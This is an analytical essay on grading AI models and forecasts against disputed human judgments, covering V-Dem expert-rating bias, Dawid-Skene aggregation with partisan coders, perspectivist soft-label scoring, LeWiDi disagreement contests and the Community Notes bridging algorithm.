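V-Dem publishes an interval with each estimate. The software draws 1,800 plausible values of z, and the 68% interval is the narrowest range that contains 68% of them. If the model is right, the true value has a 68% chance of lying inside, so about one interval in three should miss it. A 95% interval is wider and should miss one time in twenty. V-Dem's *Methodology* says that when two intervals do not overlap, readers can be confident that measurement error does not explain the difference. Pemstein and colleagues call this a reasonable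 rule of thumb but prefer to calculate the probability of a change directly from the draws.

These probabilities all depend on the model, which its designers say "largely assumes away" any systematic bias beyond differences in thresholds. The model allows experts to make mistakes but assumes they are right on average. With everything else fixed, the variance of z is 1/(1 + Σβ), where β is 1/σ for each expert. Five experts with β = 1 give a standard deviation of 0.41, and ten give 0.30. The interval narrows even if all ten learned about the country from the same newspaper. If they all misjudge the country in the same direction, the interval shifts in that direction but gets no wider.

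### The dispute over democratic backsliding

V-Dem reported in 2023 that the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1986 level by 2022. In 2024 the political scientists Little and Meng asked, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, whether such declines came more from changes in how experts rated countries than from changes in the countries themselves. They collected indicators that need little judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

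Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They seriously tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend over time. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments jailed more journalists from about 2000 but murders of journalists fell from about 2008. Little and Meng averaged twelve of their indicators into an index, which was almost at its highest level in 2020, while V-Dem's average had declined modestly.

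Little and Meng suggest that something may have influenced all the experts at once. If news coverage of authoritarian leaders makes every expert a little harsher, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in harshness. V-Dem's model adjusts for experts who are always strict, but not for experts who all become stricter together. Little and Meng also consider whether leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways that their indicators miss. They doubt that this explains everything, because leaders who succeeded at it should be winning more elections.

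Levitsky and Way note in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that V-Dem's experts rated Ukraine as becoming less democratic under a new government that held relatively free elections, tolerated varied media and arrested no opposition leaders. Because experts do not record their reasons, Levitsky and Way write that "we can only guess" why they gave this rating.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. Between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. General pessimism among experts should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. Scores also fell more often for freedom of expression and the repression of civil society than for the conduct of elections. The team then checked whether experts had lowered their scores for earlier years.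 Fewer than 1.4% had changed any past score since 2019, and those who had were not systematically more pessimistic.

Their criticism of the rival index is strong. The index gives the absence of term limits the same weight as the absence of voting rights, and 43% of its country-years lack at least a quarter of the indicators. Agreement between observers also doesn't make a measure accurate. Everyone could agree on which countries have "democratic" in their official names, but that test would count North Korea as a democracy. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) has since used the dispute to distinguish three aspects of objectivity.

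Knutsen and colleagues do concede the central point, that the model "likely would be unable to adjust" if all of a country's experts became stricter at once. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng accept that their index is not a proper democracy score and should not be used as one. But they note that none of their critics disputes the election figures, and that none of the tests for bias directly examines the kind they proposed. They are right about the test of past scores, because an expert can grade this year too harshly without regrading 2005. The uneven pattern across countries is better evidence for V-Dem, though it would not rule out a bias that affects only the subjects most in the news.

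The journal issue that carried this exchange also included *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), in which Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence by using observable facts to predict the scores of three democracy indices. They found a decline that began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested. Two of the four authors, Gerring and Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply.

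Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues then surveyed 334 V-Dem experts for *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), and 88% thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. To test whether thinking about global decline made experts gloomier about local democracy, they asked a random half about the world before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, this group rated their country's trend at 0.31 and the other half rated theirs at 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the same prompt made experts gloomier about local restaurants by 0.08, which was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep a general mood from affecting their judgments in their own field.

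The experiment is weaker than it looks, because changing the order of two questions barely alters a belief that 88% of the experts already hold. Marquardt and colleagues also simulated how experts' views of global trends relate to their actual ratings of liberal democracy. The predicted change in ratings was −0.03 for a panel as pessimistic as the real one and +0.04 for an equally optimistic one. They call this difference small, which it is on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average change the surveyed experts recorded on those items between 2012 and 2023 was also only −0.03. If pessimism caused the whole difference, it could account for the entire decline. The correlation does not establish that pessimism was the cause, since experts may judge the world by the country they know best.

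Overall, the evidence favours a modest decline in democracy, concentrated in a minority of countries. A model that forecast in 2012 that the world would become less democratic would score well against V-Dem's average and badly against Little and Meng's index. An evaluator could not tell from V-Dem's uncertainty intervals which grade to believe.

### Seven coders against three

Shared errors do more damage when the judges belong to rival camps. Suppose ten coders, seven from one camp and three from another, mark 100 claims about the past as true or false. Sixty claims are neutral, such as who won a football match, and all ten coders agree on them apart from random slips on one item in twenty. The other forty are political. The two camps take opposite positions on every one of these, and each coder follows their own camp's position, with the same rate of slips. True and false answers are equally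 common among the neutral claims and among the political ones.

Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority vote, which on political claims is nearly always the larger camp's position. Each of the seven judges in that camp matches the majority about 95% of the time. Each of the three in the smaller camp matches it on 95% of the neutral claims but only 5% of the political ones. Since 60% of the claims are neutral and 40% are political, their average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The method therefore rates these three as barely better than chance and gives them less weight. The next round produces the same answers with more confidence, and the estimates converge.

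Consider a political claim that all seven call true and all three call false. The model's odds that it is true are

(0.95/0.05)⁷ × (0.41/0.59)³ ≈ 300 million to 1.

The raw vote was 7 to 3. The calculation doesn't depend on which camp is right, so the result would be the same even if the three were correct about every political claim. An AI model that always sided with the three would score about 60 out of 100 on this answer key, and one that always sided with the seven nearly 100. If the evaluator had hired seven coders from the other camp, the two models would swap scores.

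The calculation fails because Dawid and Skene's model assumes that judges' errors are independent: given the true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another judge more or less likely to make it. But on a political claim, one judge's answer predicts the answers of the whole camp. The model multiplies the probabilities of seven answers as if they were separate observations, even though they reflect one shared belief.

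Knutsen and colleagues argue that a related feature of V-Dem's model protects its ratings when only a few of a country's experts turn pessimistic. The model tends to rate those experts as less reliable and reduces their influence. This helps if they are wrong, but it would reduce their influence just as much if they were right. V-Dem's panels are probably much less divided than the ten coders. Knutsen and colleagues cite a study of V-Dem's corruption ratings that found no sign that experts who support free markets rate free-market economies more leniently.

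### Three possible remedies

If an evaluator hired five coders from each camp, a simple majority vote would produce ties on most political claims, which would at least reflect the disagreement accurately. Dawid and Skene's model would break those ties. It fits the votes better when it treats one camp as accurate and the other as unreliable than when it treats all ten coders as mediocre. Because it fits equally well whichever camp it favours, a few random coding errors would determine which camp's answers it treats as correct.

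Another remedy is to anchor the error rates with items whose answers are already known. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with 400 human-labelled examples when combining the answers of two AI classifiers. If the evaluator measured reliability only on neutral claims, all ten coders would score 95%, and the three would not be rated less reliable than the seven. But the odds on the divided claim would still be 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1, in favour of the seven. Anchor items on political claims would help more, but they need answers that both camps accept, and contested claims do not have those. V-Dem's vignettes have a similar limit because they name no country or year, so they can show which coders are strict but not which are lenient towards a party they favour.

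The most direct remedy is to include camp membership in the model. If the errors within a camp have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings carries as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, seven coders count as 1.09 independent coders and three count as 1.07. This removes the false confidence and nearly all of the majority's advantage. But ρ is hard to estimate, because seven coders who agree because of a shared bias produce the same votes as seven who agree because they are right, so someone has to use information from outside the data to judge which is the case.

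Other models let the answer differ by group. Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe one called NUTMEG in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for handling disagreement. NUTMEG estimates competence and predicts labels separately for each demographic group. Xu and Jurgens also warn that group identity does not reliably predict an individual's labels. Such a model could rate all ten coders as competent and return "true" for one camp and "false" for the other. The evaluator would then have two answers to each political claim and no statistical reason to prefer either.

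## The case for keeping disagreement in the score

An evaluator with one answer from each political camp still has to choose between them before computing an ordinary Brier score. Perspectivists think people who build and test AI models should preserve differing human judgments in both the data and the scoring, instead of merging them into one label. If six of ten judges say yes, the model's target is the six-to-four split. A model that answers yes with complete confidence is then mistaken, because it failed to predict that four judges would say no.

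The idea comes from research in which people label texts and images. In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption that every example has one correct label. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, summarise the sources of disagreement that Aroyo and Welty identified, all of which a majority label hides. Sometimes the instructions are unclear. Annotators marking places and organisations may not know how to label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ...", where it stands for a government. Sometimes the text lacks context, as when a reader can't tell whether the writer of a slur belongs to the group it insults. And sometimes annotators differ in experience and attitude.

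Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing answers cannot all be right. She reserves "variation" for plausible differences and treats slips of attention as errors. She accepts that a single right answer makes sense for questions on which people agree, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", but objects that researchers assume one out of habit for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

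*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) defines a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. A weak perspectivist collects many judgments on each example but may still reduce them to one label. Weighting judges by their reliability, as Dawid and Skene did, counts as weak perspectivism. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels while training and testing the model, so only the strong form changes what the model must predict.

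Basile and colleagues argue that majority labels make the larger group's opinion look like objective advice. Their argument extends beyond matters of taste. When pathologists graded ovarian tumours, for example, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system trained on one label per tumour would not learn which cases the specialists disagree on. Basile and colleagues admit that their approach costs more because each example needs several judges, and that models are harder to test without a single right answer.

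### Telling mistakes from real differences

Keeping every label also keeps the annotators' mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built to separate mistakes from real disagreement. The researchers took 500 pairs of short texts from a standard task called natural language inference, in which annotators say whether the first text makes the second true, makes it false or does neither. Four annotators gave every pair one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, each of them read all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

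One text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. An annotator first thought this contradicted the statement "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5", but rejected their own explanation on rereading it. The contradiction label therefore counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators found the explanation acceptable. The label "neither" remained, because the text gives a lowest price but no highest one.

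The annotators had attached 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, and 129 of these, or 15%, were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. So labelling errors explained part of the disagreement, but many pairs still had more than one label that someone was prepared to defend. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. This raised agreement to 0.69, but it reintroduces majority rule.

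Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose using the same second-round judgments to test whether a task has one truth or several. They model the chance that judge k accepts annotator i's label on item j as

logit P = constant + annotatorᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If most of the variation comes from the items, some items are hard for everyone, and it is reasonable to assume one truth. If it comes from the annotators and the pairs, with certain people regularly accepting each other's reasoning, Chew and colleagues think the task is better treated as a collection of coherent but different perspectives.

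Neither method would work as intended on a factual dispute between political camps. Suppose annotators label the claim that Maduro got the most votes in 2024. An annotator who clicked the wrong button will withdraw the label a month later, but one who trusts the electoral council will reread their own explanation and agree with it again. Chew and colleagues' test would find that annotators accept reasons from their own camp and reject those from the other, which is the pattern that is supposed to indicate several truths. Both methods can separate careless labels from sincere ones, but they can't show the evaluator which sincere labels are correct.

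### Scoring against the spread of answers

Suppose a soft label shows that a share s of the judges says yes, and the model gives yes a probability of p. The evaluator can calculate the model's Brier score against each judge's answer and take the mean:

s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s).

This has the same form as the expected Brier score of a forecaster who believes an event has probability q, with q replaced by s, the share of judges who say yes. The best answer is therefore p = s. No model can avoid the penalty s(1 − s), because no single forecast can match judges who disagree. When 60% of the judges say yes, this penalty is 0.24.

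| Probability for yes | Brier score, majority label "yes" | Mean Brier score, 60% of judges say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Switching from the majority label to the soft label reverses the ranking, moving the most confident model from first to last. Plank points out that most papers proposing new ways to learn from varied labels still test their models against a single label. On that test, a model that has learned how people are divided can score worse than one that has learned only which side is larger.

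A raw score is hard to interpret by itself because the unavoidable penalty, s(1 − s), depends on how the panel splits. A score of 0.24 is the best possible if the judges split 60 to 40, but poor if they all agree. An evaluator comparing models across several tests should subtract the penalty and report only (p − s)².

Comparisons with people need similar care, because a human judge has to say yes or no. On a large panel that splits 60 to 40, someone who says yes gets a mean score of 0.40 against the others, and someone who says no gets 0.60. The average judge scores 0.48, twice the penalty of 0.24 for a model that answers 0.6. The model could get that lower penalty with no information about the case except how people usually divide on similar ones.

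*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in studies that use language models to rate computer code and descriptions of it. Researchers often measure how well the model agrees with the median of several human ratings, then compare that with how well individual humans agree with each other. The median is steadier than any one person's rating, so the model has an easier target. To give humans the same kind of target, He, Shan and colleagues scored each rater against the median of the others. The best models from three earlier studies then fell below the human level overall.

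Selecting items because human raters disagree about them lowers the measured agreement of those same raters, which could explain why some of the models seemed better than people on the items humans disputed most. For one set of code summaries, He and colleagues put a human in the model's place and didn't use that person's ratings to choose the disputed items. That human showed the same apparent advantage.

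Tetlock had met this problem in forecasting during the research for his 2005 book. Experts whose predictions failed sometimes disputed what had happened, said they had been nearly right, or argued that the opposite mistake would have done more harm. Tetlock calculated alternative scores that made allowances for these defences. They narrowed the gap between his better and worse forecasters but did not overturn his main conclusions. Partial credit can change the score of a single forecast a good deal. If someone gave an event a probability of 0.8 and the evaluator records the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.25. It is difficult to decide who should be allowed to argue for the 0.3, but with a soft label the number at least comes from people other than the forecaster.

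### Scoring against each judge

A model can predict the split correctly and still be wrong about most of the judges. Suppose it predicts that Ana, Ben and Carla will say yes and that Dan and Eva will say no. If Carla, Dan and Eva say yes and Ana and Ben say no, the split is still three to two, but the model was wrong about four of the five judges.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, recount earlier work on content moderation by Gordon and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that merging judges' labels blurs the difference between a model's errors and disagreement among people. Gordon and colleagues proposed a method called disagreement deconvolution to separate the two. In an extreme case where every question splits the judges 60 to 40, a model that always sides with the majority is 100%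 accurate on the merged labels, yet it disagrees with 40% of the judges on every question.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third in a series of contests on learning with disagreements. The contest scored models on how well they predicted both the split among judges and individual judges' labels. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for at least one of four datasets, which covered irony in nine languages, sarcasm, paraphrases, and the first-round labels from VariErr.

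Earlier contests scored predictions of the judges' split with cross-entropy, which is the log score averaged over the judges. The organisers dropped it because later research found that it behaves counterintuitively. For irony and VariErr, they used versions of the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. If the judges split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 90 to 10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

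The sarcasm and paraphrase datasets use rating scales, on which a small miss should be penalised less than a large one. For these datasets, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to match the human ratings. In one example, a person answers Steve's "hi!" with "hi", and four people rate the reply's sarcasm as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. If a model puts all its probability on 1, a quarter of it has to move one step and another quarter two steps, a distance of 0.75. If the model puts it all on 6, the distance is 4.25.

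The Manhattan distance has its own weakness when panels are small. Suppose 70% of all readers would call a reply ironic, and five of them label it. The observed share will most often be 0.6 or 0.8, and it can never be 0.7. The expected distance is slightly smaller for a model that predicts 0.8 than for one that predicts the true share of 0.7. The absolute difference between a forecast and an outcome favours exaggeration for the same reason. The squared error (p − s)² avoids this because its expected value is always lowest at the true share. Items in the irony dataset had about five annotators on average, so the effect could matter there.

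For individual judges, the basic measure is the error rate. With a judges and yes-or-no labels, it is

(1/a) Σ |tₖ − pₖ|,

where tₖ is judge k's label, pₖ is the model's prediction of it, and both are 0 or 1. On a rating scale, the organisers divide each gap by the range of the scale. Predicting 4 for someone who answered 2 on the sarcasm scale costs 2/5, or 0.4.

| Dataset | Annotators in total | Lowest error by any team | Error from always giving the commonest label |
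|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The best models improved most on the datasets with only four annotators. On the irony dataset, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common label, and Leonardelli and colleagues suspect this was because the dataset had so many annotators. The written explanations in the two small datasets may also have contributed to the difference, since the leading systems used them.

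The overall winner, Opt-ICL, shows a language model many of one person's earlier labels and asks how that person would label the next text. Its developers found that these examples greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. The three highest-ranked systems all derived the split from their predictions for individuals. Knowing how particular people judge seems to be a good way to predict how a group will divide.

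That result is less encouraging for grading predictions about contested events. Every annotator in the LeWiDi test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not measure how well the systems would predict new annotators. A disputed election usually has new judges. If the judges are the same as before, a model can improve its score by learning how they judge instead of how to forecast the election, just as Polymarket traders learned to forecast how people would vote on the ruling.

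### The people whom models predict worst

The available evidence suggests that models are worst at predicting minority opinions, even though perspectivists often defend their approach as a way of protecting them. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They measured how unusual each annotator was by the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently, and compared this with the size of each algorithm's errors for that annotator, adjusting for some datasets being harder for some algorithms.

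For people one standard deviation more unusual than average, squared error was higher by 0.025 of the scale's squared range. On a 100-point scale, that would add about 250 to the mean squared error. The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one of the six families of algorithms. They also expected models to do worse for people who had labelled fewer texts, but found no significant effect.

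Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because an algorithm with little data about a person has to guess something near the average, which is a worse guess for unusual people. But if that were the full explanation, the effect of sparse data should have been easier to find, since more labels ought to reveal how a person differs from the rest. The study is correlational and is not about political camps as such, but it still gives evaluators a good reason to report errors separately for each camp. If a model is wrong about 10% of the answers from seven judges and 60% of those from the other three, its mean error of 25% hides the difference between the two groups.

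Khurana and colleagues want evaluators to look at much more than the mean. They set out seven things that a model should do:

1. recognise whether a question has more than one defensible answer;
2. recognise what kind of question it is;
3. recognise why people answer it differently;
4. predict the answers accurately;
5. match the frequency of each opinion;
6. represent all perspectives, including those of minorities;
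7. convey them to the user without making the response hard to use.

They checked 64 papers against this list. Most papers tested the fourth item, none explicitly tested the second, and none looked at the seventh. These counts are rough because the search was not exhaustive and only one person classified each paper. The lack of explicit tests of the second item matters most for contested outcomes, because the case for a soft label depends on what kind of question the judges are answering.

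Khurana and colleagues distinguish ambiguous questions from "polyphonic" ones. A question is ambiguous if someone needs more information to know what it means, and polyphonic if its meaning is clear but people can validly give different answers. Whether the American raid on Caracas was an "invasion" is ambiguous until someone defines the word. Whether Venezuela's 2024 election was "democratic" can remain polyphonic even after everyone has read the same observers' report. Whether González got more votes than Maduro is neither, because it has one correct answer even if half the judges reject it.

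The vote count is harder to handle than the raid or the word "democratic". When judges split over the raid, it makes sense to ask them again with a clearer definition. Their split over "democratic" fairly describes how people apply their values, so a soft label records a real disagreement.

### Sixty per cent likely, or sixty per cent of judges

A forecast of 0.6 normally means an event has a 60% chance of happening. Under a soft label, it can also mean that 60% of the judges will say the event happened. Critics object that these are different claims, and the formula confirms that they are.

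Let S be the share of judges who will say yes, which the forecaster doesn't yet know. The mean Brier score for a forecast p will be S(1 − p)² + (1 − S)p². This is linear in S, so the expected score for a given forecast depends only on the average value of S. Suppose that in one election everybody trusts the count, and there is a 60% chance that all the judges will say the incumbent won. In another, a dispute is certain, and exactly 60% of the judges will say the incumbent won. In both cases the best forecast is 0.6 and its expected score is 0.24, even though the first forecaster is unsure how people will vote and the second may know exactly what will happen.

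Asking the model for more than one number solves this. Pastor and Oostdijk studied 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five people had judged whether the writer of each tweet left part of an argument unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk trained a model to give a probability to each possible number of yes votes, from zero to five. Its predictions therefore show both the likely majority answer and how much readers are likely to disagree. The model was as good as an ordinary classifier at predicting the majority answer, and better at predicting the spread of votes on every measure used.

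With five judges for each election, the first forecaster would put a probability of 0.6 on a 5–0 vote and 0.4 on 0–5, while the second would put nearly all the probability on 3–2. The two forecasts have the same average vote, but a single result is enough to distinguish them. I think this is a complete answer in principle.

Keeping disagreement in the score makes forecasting harder, because forecasters must predict the dispute over an event as well as the event itself. It also requires several judges for every question.

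### Who sits on the panel

A soft label also depends on who was available to judge. Chance alone makes a small panel unreliable. If 60% of a population would say yes, the share saying yes in a random sample of n people has a standard error of √(0.24/n), which is 0.22 for five people and 0.05 for a hundred. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 judges for a yes-or-no question, so that a clear majority can be statistically significant. A larger sample doesn't correct the bias introduced when an evaluator recruits mainly from one camp.

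Suppose seven judges from one camp say yes and three from the other say no. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.7 gets a mean Brier score of 0.21. With three judges from the first camp and seven from the second, the same answer would get a worse score of 0.37. The grade still depends on which judges the evaluator recruits, though less than it would under a hard label, which would flip from yes to no.

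Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that choice explicit. According to Xu and Jurgens, the method uses the text, the annotator's record and demographic information to predict how individual annotators would vote, then lets the user choose any jury composition. If members of one camp vote yes 95% of the time and members of the other 5%, a jury with seven members of the first camp and three of the second gives an expected share of yes votes of 0.68. An evaluator can publish that figure alongside the results for an evenly divided jury (0.50) and for one with the numbers reversed (0.32).

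Someone still has to choose the jury. For a Venezuelan election it could represent registered voters, all adult citizens including those abroad, or specialists in elections, and each choice favours some camp. Xu and Jurgens note that most work on fairness in this field measures differences between groups without saying what a fair result would be. Perspectivists can reasonably reply that a majority label also depends on a jury, and that people who use such labels seldom say who was on it. That is a good argument for publishing who was on every jury, but it isn't a reason to prefer any particular one.

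Xu and Jurgens cite Valette (2024), who links some of the disagreement on finely graded scales to poor working conditions that make annotators less consistent. An evaluator who keeps all the disagreement may therefore be grading a model partly on how well it predicts annotators' tiredness. Xu and Jurgens also report research that found annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

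Inconsistency on that scale could make a panel whose members all agree appear to split 85 to 15. Suppose each person gives the opposite of their real answer with probability e, independently each time. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 0.25 when e is about 0.15. Asking people the same question twice, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues in effect did, would reveal much of this false disagreement. Better pay and shorter shifts might prevent some of it.

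### Credit for organised falsehood

The most serious objection is that keeping disagreement in the score can penalize a model for getting the facts right. Suppose the tally sheets show that González won, but 40 of 100 judges say Maduro did because their party says so. A model that gives González a probability of 0.99 gets a mean Brier score of 0.39, while one that gives him 0.6 gets 0.24. The second model scores better because a party persuaded people to deny the count, and its advantage would grow with each additional judge the party persuaded.

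Perspectivists do not generally claim that every answer is valid. Plank excludes errors from her definition of variation, and Khurana and colleagues say that a model can predict the right answer when a question has only one. An evaluator who followed them would leave the 40 denials out of the target. But somebody would first have to rule that the denials are errors, and the camps disagree about that. The second-round check from VariErr would not help, since loyal party members would stand by their answers.

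A split among judges is still informative on some factual questions. If a hundred election statisticians independently examine incomplete returns and 60 conclude that González won, the split gives some indication of how strong the evidence is, and 0.6 may be a reasonable probability. The same is true of pathologists examining a difficult tumour. A 60–40 split among party members who have not looked at the returns gives no such indication. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases, so the evaluator needs to know how the judges reached their answers before treating the label as a guide to the facts.

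Perspectivists could defend the soft score better if they stopped presenting it as a measure of accuracy about the event. "What share of Venezuelan adults will tell a pollster that Maduro won?" has a single answer, and people who disagree about the election could agree to resolve the question with the same poll. A model could give González a 99% chance of having won the most votes and also predict that 40% of the public will say otherwise. Scoring the two predictions separately would reward an accurate forecast of public opinion without penalizing the model for being right about the count.

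## The case for counting only what opposing sides accept

Graders who score the vote count separately from public opinion still have to decide who got more votes. Supporters of bridging would accept an answer only when people who usually disagree with each other endorse it. A Maduro supporter who says Maduro won may be speaking out of loyalty, but loyalty can't explain why a Maduro supporter would say he lost. If government and opposition supporters both say he lost, they are probably responding to the evidence.

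An invented example shows how much it matters who accepts a claim. Suppose a claim helps camp A and hurts camp B. Members of A accept claims like it 95% of the time when they are true and 90% when they are false, while members of B accept them 40% of the time when they are true and 5% when they are false. If a member of A accepts the claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a member of B accepts it, they are multiplied by 0.40/0.05, or 8. If a member of B rejects it, they are multiplied by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so an evaluator learns a lot when B accepts the claim but little when B rejects it.

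### How Community Notes decides

X, formerly Twitter, runs the largest bridging system, Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Notes that pass appear under the post for everyone. When the programme began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note passed if 84% of its raters called it helpful, so one side could get any note published if it supplied enough of the raters. In February 2022 Twitter replaced that rule with an algorithm that its staff describe in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022).

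The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ,

where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, iᵤ is the user's leniency, and iₙ is the note's own quality. The last term multiplies the user's position on an axis by the note's position on it. Nobody tells the algorithm who is left-wing or right-wing. It picks the positions that best reproduce the ratings, which puts people who rate alike close together. The product is positive when user and note are on the same side, so it absorbs the approval that a note gets from its own camp. Only iₙ decides publication. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if iₙ was at least 0.40, counted as not helpful at −0.08 or below, and otherwise stayed undecided.

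Suppose camp A sits at +1 and camp B at −1, everyone is equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.3. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| | "Helpful" in camp A | "Helpful" in camp B | Overall share | Position fₙ | Quality iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note loved by one camp | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note liked by both | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first note, camp A's ratings give 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and camp B's give 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so iₙ is 0.2. The old rule would have published this note and held back the second, and the new rule does the opposite. In this example, iₙ is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus the baseline, so adding another thousand raters from camp A would not change it.

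That arithmetic leaves out a penalty on large values, which matters when only one camp rates a note. If twenty members of A call a note helpful and nobody from B rates it, the ratings determine only the sum of iₙ and fₙ, which is about 0.7. The penalty is five times heavier on iₙ than on fₙ, so the algorithm attributes most of the approval to the note's position and leaves iₙ at 0.12, far below the threshold.

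A note now needs more than a high iₙ. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes extra models for particular topics and groups of users, and a rule that a note's position must be within 0.5 of the centre. In practice a note also needs about ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme.

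Since September 2025, AI programs have also been allowed to write notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the team's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the seven months to March 2026, found that raters approved 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones.

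### Accuracy, trust and sharing

Twitter tested the algorithm in surveys that showed some users a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Twitter used the same survey to pick the best of several candidate algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, although that survey used a lower threshold for including notes.

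Bridging helped most with Republicans, who trust fact-checkers less than Democrats do. Republicans rated its notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the comparison methods, while Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. Even so, only about half of Republicans found the notes chosen by bridging helpful, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats.

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. That is a good result on a divisive subject, but the study covers only that subject, which has an unusually large scientific literature.

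For *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten independent evaluators to rate 160 notes, half from before the 2022 change and half from after. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). So the evidence that bridging selects better notes than a supermajority does is weaker than the evidence that it selects notes more people accept.

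Notes affect what people share. In a randomised test on Twitter, users who could see a post's note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post. Miller and colleagues cite later studies that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared and 62% less spread overall. These results matter more to a platform than to someone building an answer key, because a persuasive false note would also reduce sharing.

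### Most notes never appear

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes with enough ratings to analyse. The share published was 27.2% for notes about scams, 12.6% for Ukraine and Russia, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza.

The rate for elections was already low in 2024, when fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes written in the three days before the US election reached helpful status, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2024). Before the 2026 midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it checked on X (EconoTimes, *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged*, 2026). Meta has copied the system, and notes on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking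 site had debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

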